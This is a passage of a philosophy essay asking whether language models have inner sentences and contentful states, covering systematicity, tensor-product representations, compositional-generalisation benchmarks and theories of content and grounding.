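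*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates the point with minds whose language has only four sentences. In English these might be "Jerry loves Jerry", "Jerry loves Paul", "Paul loves Jerry" and "Paul loves Paul". A mind could store the four as an unstructured list and use them perfectly. But a list could just as well have three entries, so it does not explain why all these minds have all four sentences. A mind that has symbols for Jerry, Paul and loving, and a rule for combining them, can form all four without storing each one separately.

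A symbol system can also have gaps, since a designer could add a rule that only Jerry's name may come first. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept this but reply that such a rule would be an extra complication that needs justifying, whereas a symbol system without it is systematic by default. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes systematicity a default rather than a guarantee, and other things might make it the default too. In 1990, David Braddon-Mitchell and John Fitzpatrick proposed an evolutionary explanation. For a language model, training might explain it. Texts describe the same people both loving and being loved, and a network that reuses what it has learned about a name in both positions needs less capacity than one that learns each sentence separately.

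The premise about implementation matters most for the question of inner sentences. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) quotes Fodor and Pylyshyn as having "no principled objection" to networks that implement a symbol system. They thought only that psychologists could ignore how such networks work internally. But a trained network that implemented a symbol system would contain inner sentences, so the 1988 argument does not rule them out. It shows at most that being a network is not enough to have them.

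### Evans's generality constraint

The British philosopher Gareth Evans had made a related claim about concepts in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Suppose someone can think that the door is locked. Evans held that if she also has the concept of being blue, she must be able to think that the door is blue, and if she can think about the safe, she must be able to think that the safe is locked. He called this requirement the *generality constraint*. Fodor and Pylyshyn treated systematicity as a fact about minds that science has to explain, but Evans treated it as a condition on having concepts at all. On his view, a creature that could represent Jerry as loving Paul but not Paul as loving Jerry would lack the concept of loving.

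Evans held that someone who thinks that the door is locked exercises two abilities, one for thinking about the door and one for thinking of things as locked, and that she uses each of them in other thoughts too. The stored list of four sentences fails this condition because it involves four separate abilities. Evans did not infer that thoughts have physical parts, and a network might meet the condition without having anything that looks like an inner word. One could test this by damaging the network until it could no longer handle "the door is locked". If the damage had affected a single ability to think of things as locked, the network should also have trouble with "the safe is locked" and "no window is locked".

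### Smolensky's tensor products

Connectionists soon replied that networks can have structured representations. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) pointed to many attempts to build such representations and concluded that structure could not be the main point of disagreement. One of the best-known methods is Paul Smolensky's *tensor product*, which combines a vector for a *filler*, such as Jerry, with a vector for a *role*, such as the one who loves.

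To see why roles are necessary, let Jerry be (1, 2) and Paul (3, 1). If a network represented "Jerry loves Paul" by adding these vectors, the result would be (4, 3), but "Paul loves Jerry" would also be (4, 3). Smolensky therefore *binds* each filler to its role first, by multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role. Let the lover role be (0.6, 0.8) and the loved role (0.8, −0.6). Binding Jerry to the lover role and Paul to the loved role gives

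$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\\1.2 & 1.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & -0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.4 & -1.8\\0.8 & -0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The network adds the two products to get a single pattern for "Jerry loves Paul", which four units can hold. The same procedure gives a different pattern for "Paul loves Jerry":

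$$\text{Jerry loves Paul}=\begin{pmatrix}3 & -1\\2 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{Paul loves Jerry}=\begin{pmatrix}2.6 & 1.8\\2.2 & -0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

To find out who does the loving in the first pattern, the network multiplies each row by the lover role and adds up the results. The top row gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, and the bottom row gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The answer is (1, 2), which is Jerry. Using the loved role instead gives (3, 1), which is Paul. This works because the two role vectors are perpendicular and have a length of 1. When the network multiplies the lover role by itself in this way, it gets 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so Jerry comes back unchanged. When it multiplies the lover role by the loved role, it gets 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so Paul drops out. (The example leaves out loving itself. A third role could hold it, but each role vector would then need at least three numbers for all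 of them to be perpendicular.)

### Whether the parts can be causes

In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that Jerry's vector is not present in such a pattern. In a classical symbol system, the parts are present whenever the whole is, as the word "Jerry" is present in the printed sentence "Jerry loves Paul". But the four units hold 3, −1, 2 and 1, and Jerry's vector does not appear among them. A mathematician can calculate it from the pattern, but Fodor and McLaughlin argued that only what is present can have effects. They concluded that thinking cannot operate on the parts of a tensor product as it operates on the parts of an inner sentence, and that Smolensky had not explained why inference is systematic.

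We can test this objection by replacing Paul in the example with Mary, whose vector is (−1, 3), so that Jerry loves Mary. All four units change, and now hold −0.2, 1.4, 3.6 and −0.2. Two later units that weight their inputs by the lover role still output (1, 2). If Paul replaces Jerry as the lover, they output (3, 1). These later units respond only to who the lover is. That is a good reason to say that the lover's identity has effects, although no unit or group of units holds it separately.

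A layer of the network can even act on the structure without extracting the names:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3 & -1\\2 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.96 & 0.28\\0.28 & -0.96\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.6 & 1.8\\2.2 & -0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

This multiplication turns "Jerry loves Paul" into "Paul loves Jerry" in one step. The same weights swap the roles of any two fillers, including ones that nobody had in mind when choosing the weights. David Chalmers argued in 1993, and Lars Niklasson and Tim van Gelder in 1994, that networks can perform structure-sensitive operations on representations whose parts are not literally present.

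The test counters the claim that such parts cannot be causes, but two difficulties remain. First, the four numbers do not determine a unique set of parts. If the roles were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the pattern for "Jerry loves Paul" would contain the fillers (3, 2) and (−1, 1), which are neither Jerry nor Paul. One way of dividing the pattern is the right one only because of the weights of later layers. Second, nothing guarantees that a network will acquire those weights. Goodale and Mascarenhas report that Smolensky himself agreed that systematicity takes considerable ingenuity to achieve in a network, whereas a symbol system has it almost automatically.

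Murat Aydede questions whether tensor products are an alternative to Fodor's hypothesis. He thinks that literal parts are only one way to build constituent structure physically, and that a network whose operations respond to the kind of structure Smolensky describes may be using Mentalese.

### Six features of a language of thought

If inner sentences can take such different physical forms, researchers need a description of them that does not depend on the hardware. In 2022, Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum listed six features:

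1. *Discrete constituents*: the representation has separable parts, such as one for the door and one for being locked.
2. *Role–filler independence*: the part for Jerry is the same whether he is the lover or the loved, and each role is the same whoever fills it.
3. *Predicate–argument structure*: applying "is locked" to the door produces something that is true or false.
4. *Logical operators*: some parts work like "not", "and" or "if".
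5. *Inferential promiscuity*: the system can use the representation in many inferences, automatically and without putting it into a natural language.
6. *Abstract conceptual content*: the representation can stand for doors in general, regardless of how any particular door looks or sounds.

Quilty-Dunn and his colleagues regard these features as a cluster, so a system can have some of them and lack others. The tensor product has role–filler independence by design, and its constituents are separable in that a later layer can recover them. The rest of the network would have to supply any logical operators or inferences. Dong argues that even discrete constituents can look digital without being digital. An inner sentence with all six features could be in the belief box or be a mere supposition, so none of the features is assertoric force.

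### What hardware an inner language needs

Most arguments about the language of thought start from what people can do, but Piccinini starts from the nervous system, because he holds that representations are useless without hardware that can process them. Fodor's version requires digital hardware, which must encode each inner word as one or more digits and keep track of their order. Stronger forms of Fodor's version also require a memory separate from the processor, or programs stored in that memory. Piccinini argues that brains do not meet even the requirement for digital hardware, because neural activity is typically graded, and he considers Fodor's version refuted.

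Piccinini still allows for a language of thought. Joined-up handwriting carries sentences without being digital. Nervous systems can also divide a continuous range into categories by exaggerating the differences near a boundary, and he thinks this is enough to carry inner words. His evidence that brains do carry them comes mainly from speech. Utterances leave much of their structure unspoken, so a listener's brain has to supply it. Recordings also show neural activity that mirrors some of the structure of sentences while people produce or understand them. Many people report an inner monologue, and this inner speech has neural signatures too. His hypothesis is narrower than Fodor's because it mainly covers the thinking that goes with natural language.

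This is good evidence that brains represent the structure of sentences, but weaker evidence that people think in representations with that structure, because a brain could analyse the grammar of an utterance and store what it learned in some other form.

Two readers of the essay objected that neurons might together behave like a digital machine, much as one kind of computer can simulate another. Piccinini replies that a "virtual machine" in the computer scientist's sense needs stored instructions and memory addresses, and that brains have neither. This does not fully answer the objection, because one of the readers claimed only that the activity of large groups of neurons might map onto the discrete states of a symbol system, which could be true without anything like a stored program. Settling whether it is true would take the kind of evidence that Piccinini asks for.

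Unlike brains, language models run on digital chips. But the chip's digits encode numbers such as 0.6 rather than inner words, so digital hardware does not give a language model a language of thought in Fodor's sense. If the model has inner words, they are patterns in its activations, which is closer to what Piccinini proposes for brains.

### SCAN and COGS

Researchers have mostly tested how networks behave when given new combinations of familiar words. A large language model is trained on so much text that it is hard to know whether any combination is new to it. The tests therefore use small artificial datasets, which let experimenters control exactly what is in the training data.

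Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced one such dataset, SCAN, in 2018. It pairs simple commands with the actions they call for, such as "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP. In one test, a network learns "walk twice" and many similar commands but sees "jump" only on its own. It must then respond correctly to "jump twice". According to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026), networks that had reached high accuracy in training failed catastrophically on such recombinations.

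In COGS, a test that Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen introduced in 2020, a network must translate English sentences into logical formulas. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives the example "A hedgehog ate the cake". The formula numbers the nouns by their position in the sentence, counting from zero, so the hedgehog is x₁ and the cake is x₄. It identifies x₁ as the eater and x₄ as the thing eaten. Transformers scored 96 to 99 per cent on sentences like those in training, but only 16 to 35 per cent on sentences that differed from them in planned ways.

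These low averages combine two very different results. As Millière and Buckner explain, standard transformers are nearly perfect when a known word appears for the first time in a familiar structure, but they fail almost completely when the structure itself is new. For example, a network trained on sentences like "Emma saw the cake on the table", where "on the table" modifies the object, might then have to interpret "The cake on the table burned", where it modifies the subject.

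Later work suggests that the second kind of result is partly due to the test itself. The formulas have accidental features, such as links between a structure and its usual position in the sentence, and networks learn to rely on them. When researchers adjusted the training data to remove these features without changing the meaning, transformers did much better on new structures. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that transformers learn where words can go without learning general rules of combination.

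SCAN has a different weakness. Its output contains few dependencies between its parts, so simple models can do well without combining meanings in any interesting way. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) discusses both problems and recommends that researchers identify and control for the variables that affect generalisation, instead of trying to strip everything else out of the data. It also finds that one such variable, the diversity of types in the training data, helps transformers generalise.

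Researchers can now get nearly perfect scores on both tests. But *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) points out that the methods either add training data or drastically change the network's design, and that nobody has shown the new designs work beyond these tests. A high score from a network with built-in rules of combination is also weak evidence about what an ordinary transformer learns.

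### Learning how to learn a language

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with an ordinary transformer. They changed only how it was trained. Their method, *meta-learning for compositionality*, trains the network on a long series of small invented languages so that it learns to work out a new one from a few examples.

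Each language has four words for coloured discs and three words for operations on them. The network receives example phrases with their translations into discs, then a phrase to translate. One colour word appears only by itself in the examples, so the network has to combine it with an operation for the first time in its answer. The weights stay fixed during the test, so the network learns the new language only from the examples.

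In the language that Lake and Baroni used for their main comparison with people, the three operations work as follows (with English words in place of the invented ones):

- "Blue surround green" means blue, green, blue.
- "Green thrice" means green, green, green.
- "After" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "blue after green" means green, blue.

People did the same task without special training. Millière and Buckner report that the network was as accurate as the human participants and reproduced their typical mistakes. But Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that Lake and Baroni had trained the most human-like version of the network on people's answers as well as on the task, so its resemblance to people is not very surprising, and its mistakes do not show that it reached its answers as people do. GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from early 2023, scored 58 per cent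 on the task, but this is weak evidence about current models.

### What the critics found

Goodale and Mascarenhas examined another version of the network, which Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. It had succeeded with "green surround green after green thrice", where green is the colour that the examples show only by itself. Goodale and Mascarenhas gave it phrases of the same form, such as "blue surround green after green thrice", for which the correct answer is green, green, green, blue, green, blue. They repeated the test with different assignments of invented words to colours and operations, which should make no difference. The network was right in 1,993 of 4,320 cases, or 46 per cent. Shuffling the order of the examples, as Lake suggested, raised the figure to 64 per cent.

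The network also failed on other phrases. Out of 100 randomly generated phrases, it translated 51 correctly under every assignment of words and 25 under none. Its accuracy also depended on which colour it had seen only by itself. With the examples shuffled, it translated the phrase about surrounding correctly 76 per cent of the time when that colour was red, but 41 per cent when it was yellow.

The network also had trouble with rules slightly different from those in its training, where the operations always produced between two and eight discs. It could learn a word that meant repeating a disc three times, but not one that meant repeating it nine times or leaving it as it was. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without any fourfold repetition, those networks could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although their training included rules for three and five.

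Woydt and colleagues tested a different version of the network and found similar problems. In its worst test language, it answered only 41 per cent of the questions correctly and regularly confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice". They also found that 179 of the 200 test languages had a combination of operations that had already occurred in the 100,000 training languages, if we ignore which words stood for what. The network might therefore have recognised familiar combinations and looked up the new labels in the examples, without working out the rules.

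Defenders of the network can reply that people are not perfectly systematic either. Someone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" may stumble over a similar sentence because she is tired or dislikes someone called Bill. This is a fair reply to the occasional error, but it works less well for the missing fourfold repetition, since most adults who had learned to repeat something three and five times would presumably have no trouble with four. Goodale and Mascarenhas share this guess about people, but nobody has yet tested it by giving human participants the new phrases.

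### From behaviour to inner structure

Correct answers alone do not show that a network has inner sentences, because it could have stored each answer separately, as with the list of four sentences. Storage becomes less plausible as the language grows. With 1,000 names and 100 verbs, there are 100 million sentences of the form "Jerry loves Paul". A network that learned from a small sample of them and then handled the rest correctly would have to reuse something from one sentence to the next. Success with really new combinations is therefore evidence that the network has some kind of recurring part or ability.

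We cannot tell from a network's answers which kind of structure it has, because Fodor's literal parts, Smolensky's tensor products and a set of abilities of the sort Evans described could all lead to the same answers. Piccinini makes this a general objection to the 1988 argument in which Fodor and Pylyshyn infer from what thinkers can do that they have symbols. Even if one type of network cannot explain systematicity, another type without Fodor's symbols might.

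Failures can be more informative, depending on their pattern. A network may get one long phrase wrong only because of its length, as people do with long sentences. But if "surround" works for red and often fails for yellow, the network probably does not have a single "surround" operation that is independent of colour. That would be evidence against role–filler independence in Lake and Baroni's network, but not in a large language model, which has learned from far more varied material.

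Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that even perfect behaviour would not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, because the challenge is to explain why *all* minds are systematic. They describe the challenge correctly, but whether a particular network has inner sentences is a narrower question. Researchers could investigate it by finding the pattern that seems to stand for Jerry in "Jerry loves Paul" and replacing it with the one for Mary. If the network then answered every question about the sentence as though Mary loved Paul, and the same replacement worked in "Paul loves Jerry", they would have evidence of a part that recurs in different thoughts and affects what the network does with them.

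## What could give a network's states their content

Suppose the test with Jerry and Mary succeeds, and researchers find a pattern that a network reuses whenever a text mentions Jerry. The pattern might stand for Jerry, for the word "Jerry" or for nothing. A theory of content should determine which. It can't rely on the researchers' interpretation of the pattern, because that interpretation is a thought about Jerry, and the theory is meant to explain how anything comes to be about him.

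The words a model prints could have meaning even if its internal states have no content. A ticket machine prints "Have a pleasant journey", which is meaningful English, although nothing inside the machine is about journeys. A model's internal state would still need content of its own to be a judgement.

### The frog and the bee

Smoke carries information about fire because fires reliably cause it, but smoke drifting over an empty hillside doesn't represent anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) report in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that theories of content therefore often also require a system to use the information. A rabbit that runs from smoke because smoke goes with fire meets this requirement, as does the thermostat.

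Information and use still don't explain error. Suppose flies cause a neural state in a frog, and this state makes the frog shoot out its tongue. Now and then a passing bee causes the same state, and the frog snaps at the bee. The frog seems to have made a mistake. But if the state is about whatever reliably causes it, as Millière and Buckner explain, its content is *fly or bee*, and the frog was right. The state's use doesn't rule out this content, because the frog does the same thing in both cases. To say that snapping is appropriate to flies but not to bees, we need to know what the snapping is for.

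Naturalistic theories typically explain a state's content by its history. Frogs with a brain state that triggers snapping caught more flies and left more offspring than frogs without it, whereas snapping at bees did not help them. The state is therefore *supposed* to respond to flies, and it misrepresents when a bee causes it, much as a heart malfunctions when it stops beating.

History may not completely settle a state's content. Every fly that the frog's ancestors ate was also a small, dark, moving thing, so a state that responded to small, dark, moving things would have helped them catch food equally well. If the state is supposed to detect such things, a frog that snaps at a bee has made no error. Defenders of the theory disagree about how to choose between descriptions like "fly" and "small, dark, moving thing", and the same difficulty affects language models.

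### Millikan's theory of function

Since 1984, the American philosopher Ruth Millikan has developed the best-known theory of this kind. On her view, a thing's function is whatever its predecessors did that helps explain why more of them came to exist. A thing can therefore have a function that it fails to perform.

A heart has the function of pumping blood but isn't about blood, so having a function is not enough for having content. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024), Millikan holds that a device has content when it performs its function through a mapping between itself and some state of affairs. The function of a honeybee's dance, for example, is to send other bees to nectar, and it does this because its features correspond to the nectar's location. The dance is wrong if it corresponds to a field with no nectar.

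Sellars also explained meaning by function, but by function he meant a role in a pattern of perception, inference and action. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained network, the two networks would give the same answers. On Millikan's theory, only the trained one could have states with content, because nothing had selected the states of the other. Someone who classified states purely by their present role would treat the networks alike. Sellars might treat them differently, since his account of learning requires the pattern to exist *because* something reinforced it.

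Training does select a network's states, since it preserves the weights that reduce the loss. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with grammatical number. A network that has to predict "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" benefits from a state that tracks whether the subject is plural. Training favours the state for this reason, so tracking the subject's number becomes its function. If the state registers "singular" when the subject is "keys", it misrepresents the subject. Harding has proposed ways to test for such states. However, the state is only about a word, and it doesn't follow that anything in the network is about keys.

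### From text to the world

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether someone who knew no language could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The learner could look up a string of symbols but would find only more symbols. Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem* and thought it affected computer programs that manipulate symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model has the same problem, with vectors in place of symbols.

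Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish several things that people call "grounding". A representation has *relational grounding* if it has a place among other representations, and *referential grounding* if it connects with the thing it is about. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) uses the same distinction. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that relations alone don't solve Harnad's problem, because indefinitely many systems of representations are coherent, and something has to explain why one of them fits our world. Sellars similarly thought that inference needed picturing, because a fairy tale can be consistent too.

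Texts are causally connected to the world. A caretaker tries a door, finds it locked and writes that down, and her report may end up in a model's training data. In a later post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also depend on long causal chains, as when they learn about quarks or ancient cities from books. But a reader of such books has already seen and handled other things, which helps her understand the descriptions, whereas a text-only model has only descriptions. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that this complete dependence is a substantial difference.

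Some experiments suggest how much a model can learn about the world's structure from text. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 some colour words with their RGB codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue light (red is [255, 0, 0]). The model then did well at giving the codes for other colour words, although it had never received an image. This is fairly good evidence that its states carried information about how colours are related, but web pages often list colour names beside their codes, so the model may have learned some of the answers directly. Even a perfect match between the model's states and the colours would not establish that the states had the function of tracking colours.

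### Butlin's doubt about prediction

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin doubted that next-token prediction could supply such a function. The loss depends only on which token came next. A state that helps to predict "wet" after "It rained, so the street was" reduces the loss whether or not any street is wet, so training seems to select states for tracking text. Grindrod, who notes that Butlin has since modified his position, shares the doubt about base models. He imagines a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. A model trained on it could still predict the next token well and write new text in the same style.

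This thought experiment shows that prediction can succeed without tracking the world, but not that models trained on English never track it. People's reports contain regularities that exist because of streets and rain, and a state might help predict those reports because it carries information about the streets and rain themselves. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively argue that this happens in narrow domains with fixed rules. A model that predicts legal moves in a board game may need a state that tracks where the pieces are, because their positions determine which moves can come next. The same case is harder to make for ordinary text, where the next word also depends on what the writer believed, wanted or made up.

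### Fine-tuning for accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière rest their main argument on fine-tuning, because developers then select for answers that are accurate as well as plausible. In one common method, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers use their choices to train a *reward model*, a separate network that gives each answer a score. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, set out its loss, which for a single pair of answers is

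$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer that people preferred, $y_l$ is the other answer, and $r$ is the score. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is about 1.31, so training pushes the preferred answer's score up. Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores.

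Suppose a prompt asks for the boiling point of water at the top of Everest. The model sometimes answers 100 °C and sometimes about 70 °C, and a rater who knows some physics prefers 70. A state that carries the information that water boils at lower temperatures at high altitude helps produce the preferred answer, so fine-tuning preserves it. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, this gives the state the function of carrying that information. If the state then registered the wrong boiling point, it would misrepresent water as well as being less useful for predicting the next word. The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) concludes that a model can meet the conditions for referential grounding without a camera or a body.

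Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is relatively marginal. GPT-3 was already impressive without it, so he finds it odd to suppose that fine-tuning is what gives a model's states content. But a small amount of selection can still give an existing trait a new function. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped any animal fly. Similarly, a state that training first favoured for predicting text could later persist because it helps the model give true answers. Grindrod's objection does suggest that this account is limited, because fine-tuning can give the new function only to states that affect the answers it rewards. A model may carry information about many things that never affected those answers.

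A bigger problem is that the raters' beliefs may be false. The formula contains a term for people's preferences but none for truth. If most raters thought that water boils at 100 °C everywhere, training would favour states that led to that answer. When the raters are right, the training history is consistent both with selection for tracking the facts and with selection for tracking what raters approve of. The frog's history was similarly consistent with detecting flies and with detecting small, dark, moving things. In some tasks, developers can avoid the ambiguity by using an automatic check, such as running a program the model has written, because whether the program works doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it.

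Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, considers the grounding problem unsolved. Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment on the post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, asks how a fine-tuned model differs from a simple industrial controller, which people also adjust until it behaves successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a controller such as a thermostat may also have content, even though nobody thinks it understands heat, because they deny that having content is enough for having a mind.

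### Models that see and act

If text is too indirect to give a model's states content, adding a camera or some other sense may not be enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière test this idea with an imaginary brain implant, the *sensorigraph*, which records everything a person ever perceives and every movement she makes. Engineers fit it to millions of people at birth and train a network on the recordings to predict each few seconds of experience from what came before. The network would have richer data than any language model, and the recordings would reflect the world's structure much more closely than text does. But the network would still only be predicting the next item in a record that other people's lives had produced, so Butlin's doubt about text would apply to it too.

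According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, an image model also needs the right learning history for its states to be about more than patterns of pixels. They say the same of a language model connected to a robot. If the model only translates "bring me the cup" into commands that another program carries out, the movement of the robot's arm isn't enough to make the model's states about cups.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more interested in recent *vision-language-action* models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series. Developers train these on images, text, the robot's bodily states and sequences of actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think training preserves at least some of the internal states because they help the system choose actions that bring about a particular result in the world. If so, a state that represented a cup as further left than it was would make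 the gripper miss, and training would penalize that state.

How the robot is trained matters here. If it learns only by imitating recorded movements, the loss measures how closely it matches the recording, and the network is in much the same position as the one trained on sensorigraphs. If developers reward it when the cup actually reaches the shelf, training selects its states according to a fact about the cup. Even if a person set the goal, her opinion doesn't determine whether the gripper is holding anything.

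The same approach makes it less clear *what* has the content. Many current systems combine a language model with a memory, a search tool and programs that it can run. If such a system books a train, the content might belong to the model, to a planning component or to the whole system over time. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components might acquire content through different histories. They also take seriously the possibility that the contents are partly "alien", because a model may track features useful for prediction or reward that match no human concept.

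### Lucie's credit score

SmartCredit gave Lucie, the mortgage applicant, a score of 550. She accepts that the number represents her creditworthiness, but asks why it has that meaning. The network's arithmetic alone doesn't seem to explain this.

Cappelen and Dever answer with a form of *externalism*, the view that content depends partly on things outside the system that has it. Saul Kripke defended such a view of names. A student who knows almost nothing about Aristotle can still refer to him, because her use of the name belongs to a chain of uses that leads back to him. Cappelen and Dever think existing externalist theories are too closely tied to humans, so they look for more abstract versions that could apply to AI. On their account, SmartCredit's outputs can be about high risk because of the system's causal history, including its training on human assessors' scores.

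If a bank and a film company trained networks for different purposes and happened to end up with identical weights, both networks would give the same output for the same input, say 550. On an externalist view, the bank's 550 could be a credit score and the film company's could be a code for a musical. Examining the two networks would not reveal this difference, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to determine content from activations alone.

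This account is more convincing for the 550 than for the neuron's output of 13,483. Training compared the final scores with the assessors' scores but never compared the neuron's output with anything. A theory based on function could still assign the neuron a content if training had preserved it because it tracked, for example, late payments. But the neuron might equally track a mixture of income, age and taste in films that predicts the assessors' scores and has no name. The final score could then have a familiar content even if the states leading to it did not.

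### Borrowed meaning

Philosophers have also used externalism to explain how a model's *words* could have meaning. Emma Borg, whose view Millière and Buckner summarise, thinks a model's outputs inherit meaning from the linguistic community whose texts it learned from. When a chatbot prints "Birmingham is in England", "Birmingham" refers to the city because English speakers use the word that way. But Borg denies that the model has *original intentionality*, which is aboutness that doesn't depend on anyone else's.

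Kripke's own theory is not quite enough for this, because he required a speaker to intend to use the name as earlier speakers did. Otherwise someone who named a dog "Castro" would still be talking about the Cuban leader. It isn't obvious that a model has any such intention. Steffen Koch proposes that its design does the same job, since developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and compares models with children, who seem able to pass on a name by repeating it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's claim that models join human chains of communication, but still allows their outputs to have meaning and truth-value derivatively. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* takes the opposite view, that meaningful output requires intentions of the right kind and that models can't plausibly have them. (Names that a model invents, which Harvey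 Lederman and Kyle Mahowald discuss, are a further difficulty for theories of inheritance.)

Grindrod offers two more ways the words could have meaning. One draws on Gareth Evans, who distinguished the *producers* of a naming practice, who deal directly with the thing named, from the *consumers*, who only pick up information about it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of "Aristotle", and a text-only model could be a consumer of every name. The other draws on Millikan, who held that people keep reproducing a word because it serves both speakers and hearers. This history helps explain why a model prints "fire", since the model learned from people's use of the word, but it plays no part in explaining the marks when an ant happens to trace "fire" in the sand.

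These accounts make it plausible that chatbots print meaningful English, but they explain little about judgement. On Borg's view, a model's words have meaning, like the ticket machine's, even though the model has no original aboutness. This is close to Chisholm's view that a text is about rain because of people's thoughts. An inner state that functioned as an ·it is raining· would need more than the meaning words get from a community's use of them, because no community uses activation patterns to communicate.

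### Meaning from role

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that an account of meaning should not start with reference. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful, although no such machine exists to cause anyone's thoughts about it, and "justice" has no object that someone could point to. Piantadosi and Hill think such concepts get their meaning from their relations to other concepts. People express these relations when they write, so a model could learn them from text without encountering the things the words stand for.

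Explaining content by conceptual role works well for perpetual motion, because understanding that idea is mostly a matter of knowing what follows from it. It is less convincing for rain. A model might link "rain" to wet streets, clouds and spoiled picnics without any of its states being connected to actual rain. Piantadosi and Hill can appeal to the causal history of the training text, but then content no longer depends on role alone.

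Ned Block, an American philosopher who developed conceptual-role semantics in the 1980s, wondered whether a conceptual role *is* the content or only helps to determine it, as Millière and Buckner explain. His version, like Sellars's, also required the role to connect sensory input with behaviour, and a language model has neither in any straightforward sense. It is also unclear whether statistical relations between tokens amount to inferential ones. "Thunder" and "no lightning" both make the word "lightning" more likely in a text, but only "thunder" gives a reason to think that there was lightning.

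Arai and Tsugawa defend a different role-based account, Robert Brandom's inferentialism, on which meaning depends on norms of inference among speakers. They think it suits language models better than the truth-conditional theory, on which a sentence's meaning is the conditions under which it is true. One of their reasons is that truth for a model is relative to its training data, so the truth-conditional theory would imply that the model's language has no meaning, which they find counterintuitive. Here they assume part of what is in dispute, since *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* accepts that conclusion. Arai and Tsugawa also overlook the possibility that a printed sentence has its ordinary English truth conditions, whatever the model does with it.

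Arai and Tsugawa explain truth by consensus and find a source of norms in fine-tuning, where people's judgements shape the model's answers. But a consensus can be mistaken. If every rater preferred 100 °C for the boiling point of water on Everest, the answer would still be false. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge a tension between inferentialism and the way models work, because Brandom's theory concerns claims and reasons, while a network operates on vectors far below that level. Following Sellars, Brandom gives linguistic norms priority over mental content, so Arai and Tsugawa can remain neutral about whether the model has mental content, and their account mainly concerns its words.

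### Three machines in the rain

Mara saw the rain, inferred that she would get soaked, and took her umbrella. Sellars's three kinds of move (entry, inference and departure) would take the following forms in different machines:

| | Entry | Inference | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | Direct for text, indirect for rain | Present in its answers, with lapses | Present in writing, otherwise missing |
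| Image model | Present for what the camera shows | As above | As above |
| Robot-controlling model | Present | Has to be tested separately | Present |

A text-only model can reply to "It's raining here" with "Then you'll get wet without a coat", but it is connected to the rain through the person who typed the message. It does respond directly to the message, and can report that the message contains three words. Its departures, or moves from language to action, have a similar limit. The model can write "I'll answer in French" and then do so, but it cannot carry out "I'll take my umbrella". If the user takes an umbrella on its advice, the action is the user's. Giving the model a tool for ordering umbrellas would add a departure, though the tool would perform part of it.

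A text-only model does best at inference. Even so, Millière and Buckner report a finding by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues that models reason less accurately when logic conflicts with what is believable. People do too, so this hardly disqualifies a model, and Sellars required only a pattern of good inference. But correct inferences in a model's output don't guarantee that its internal states play corresponding roles.

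A camera gives the model the missing entry from perception into language if the model's sentence "It's raining" depends on what the camera shows, and if the model's history has given its states the function of tracking weather instead of pixels. A photograph of a window wet from a garden sprinkler would help to show whether the states track weather or pixels. The camera does not affect the model's departures from language into action.

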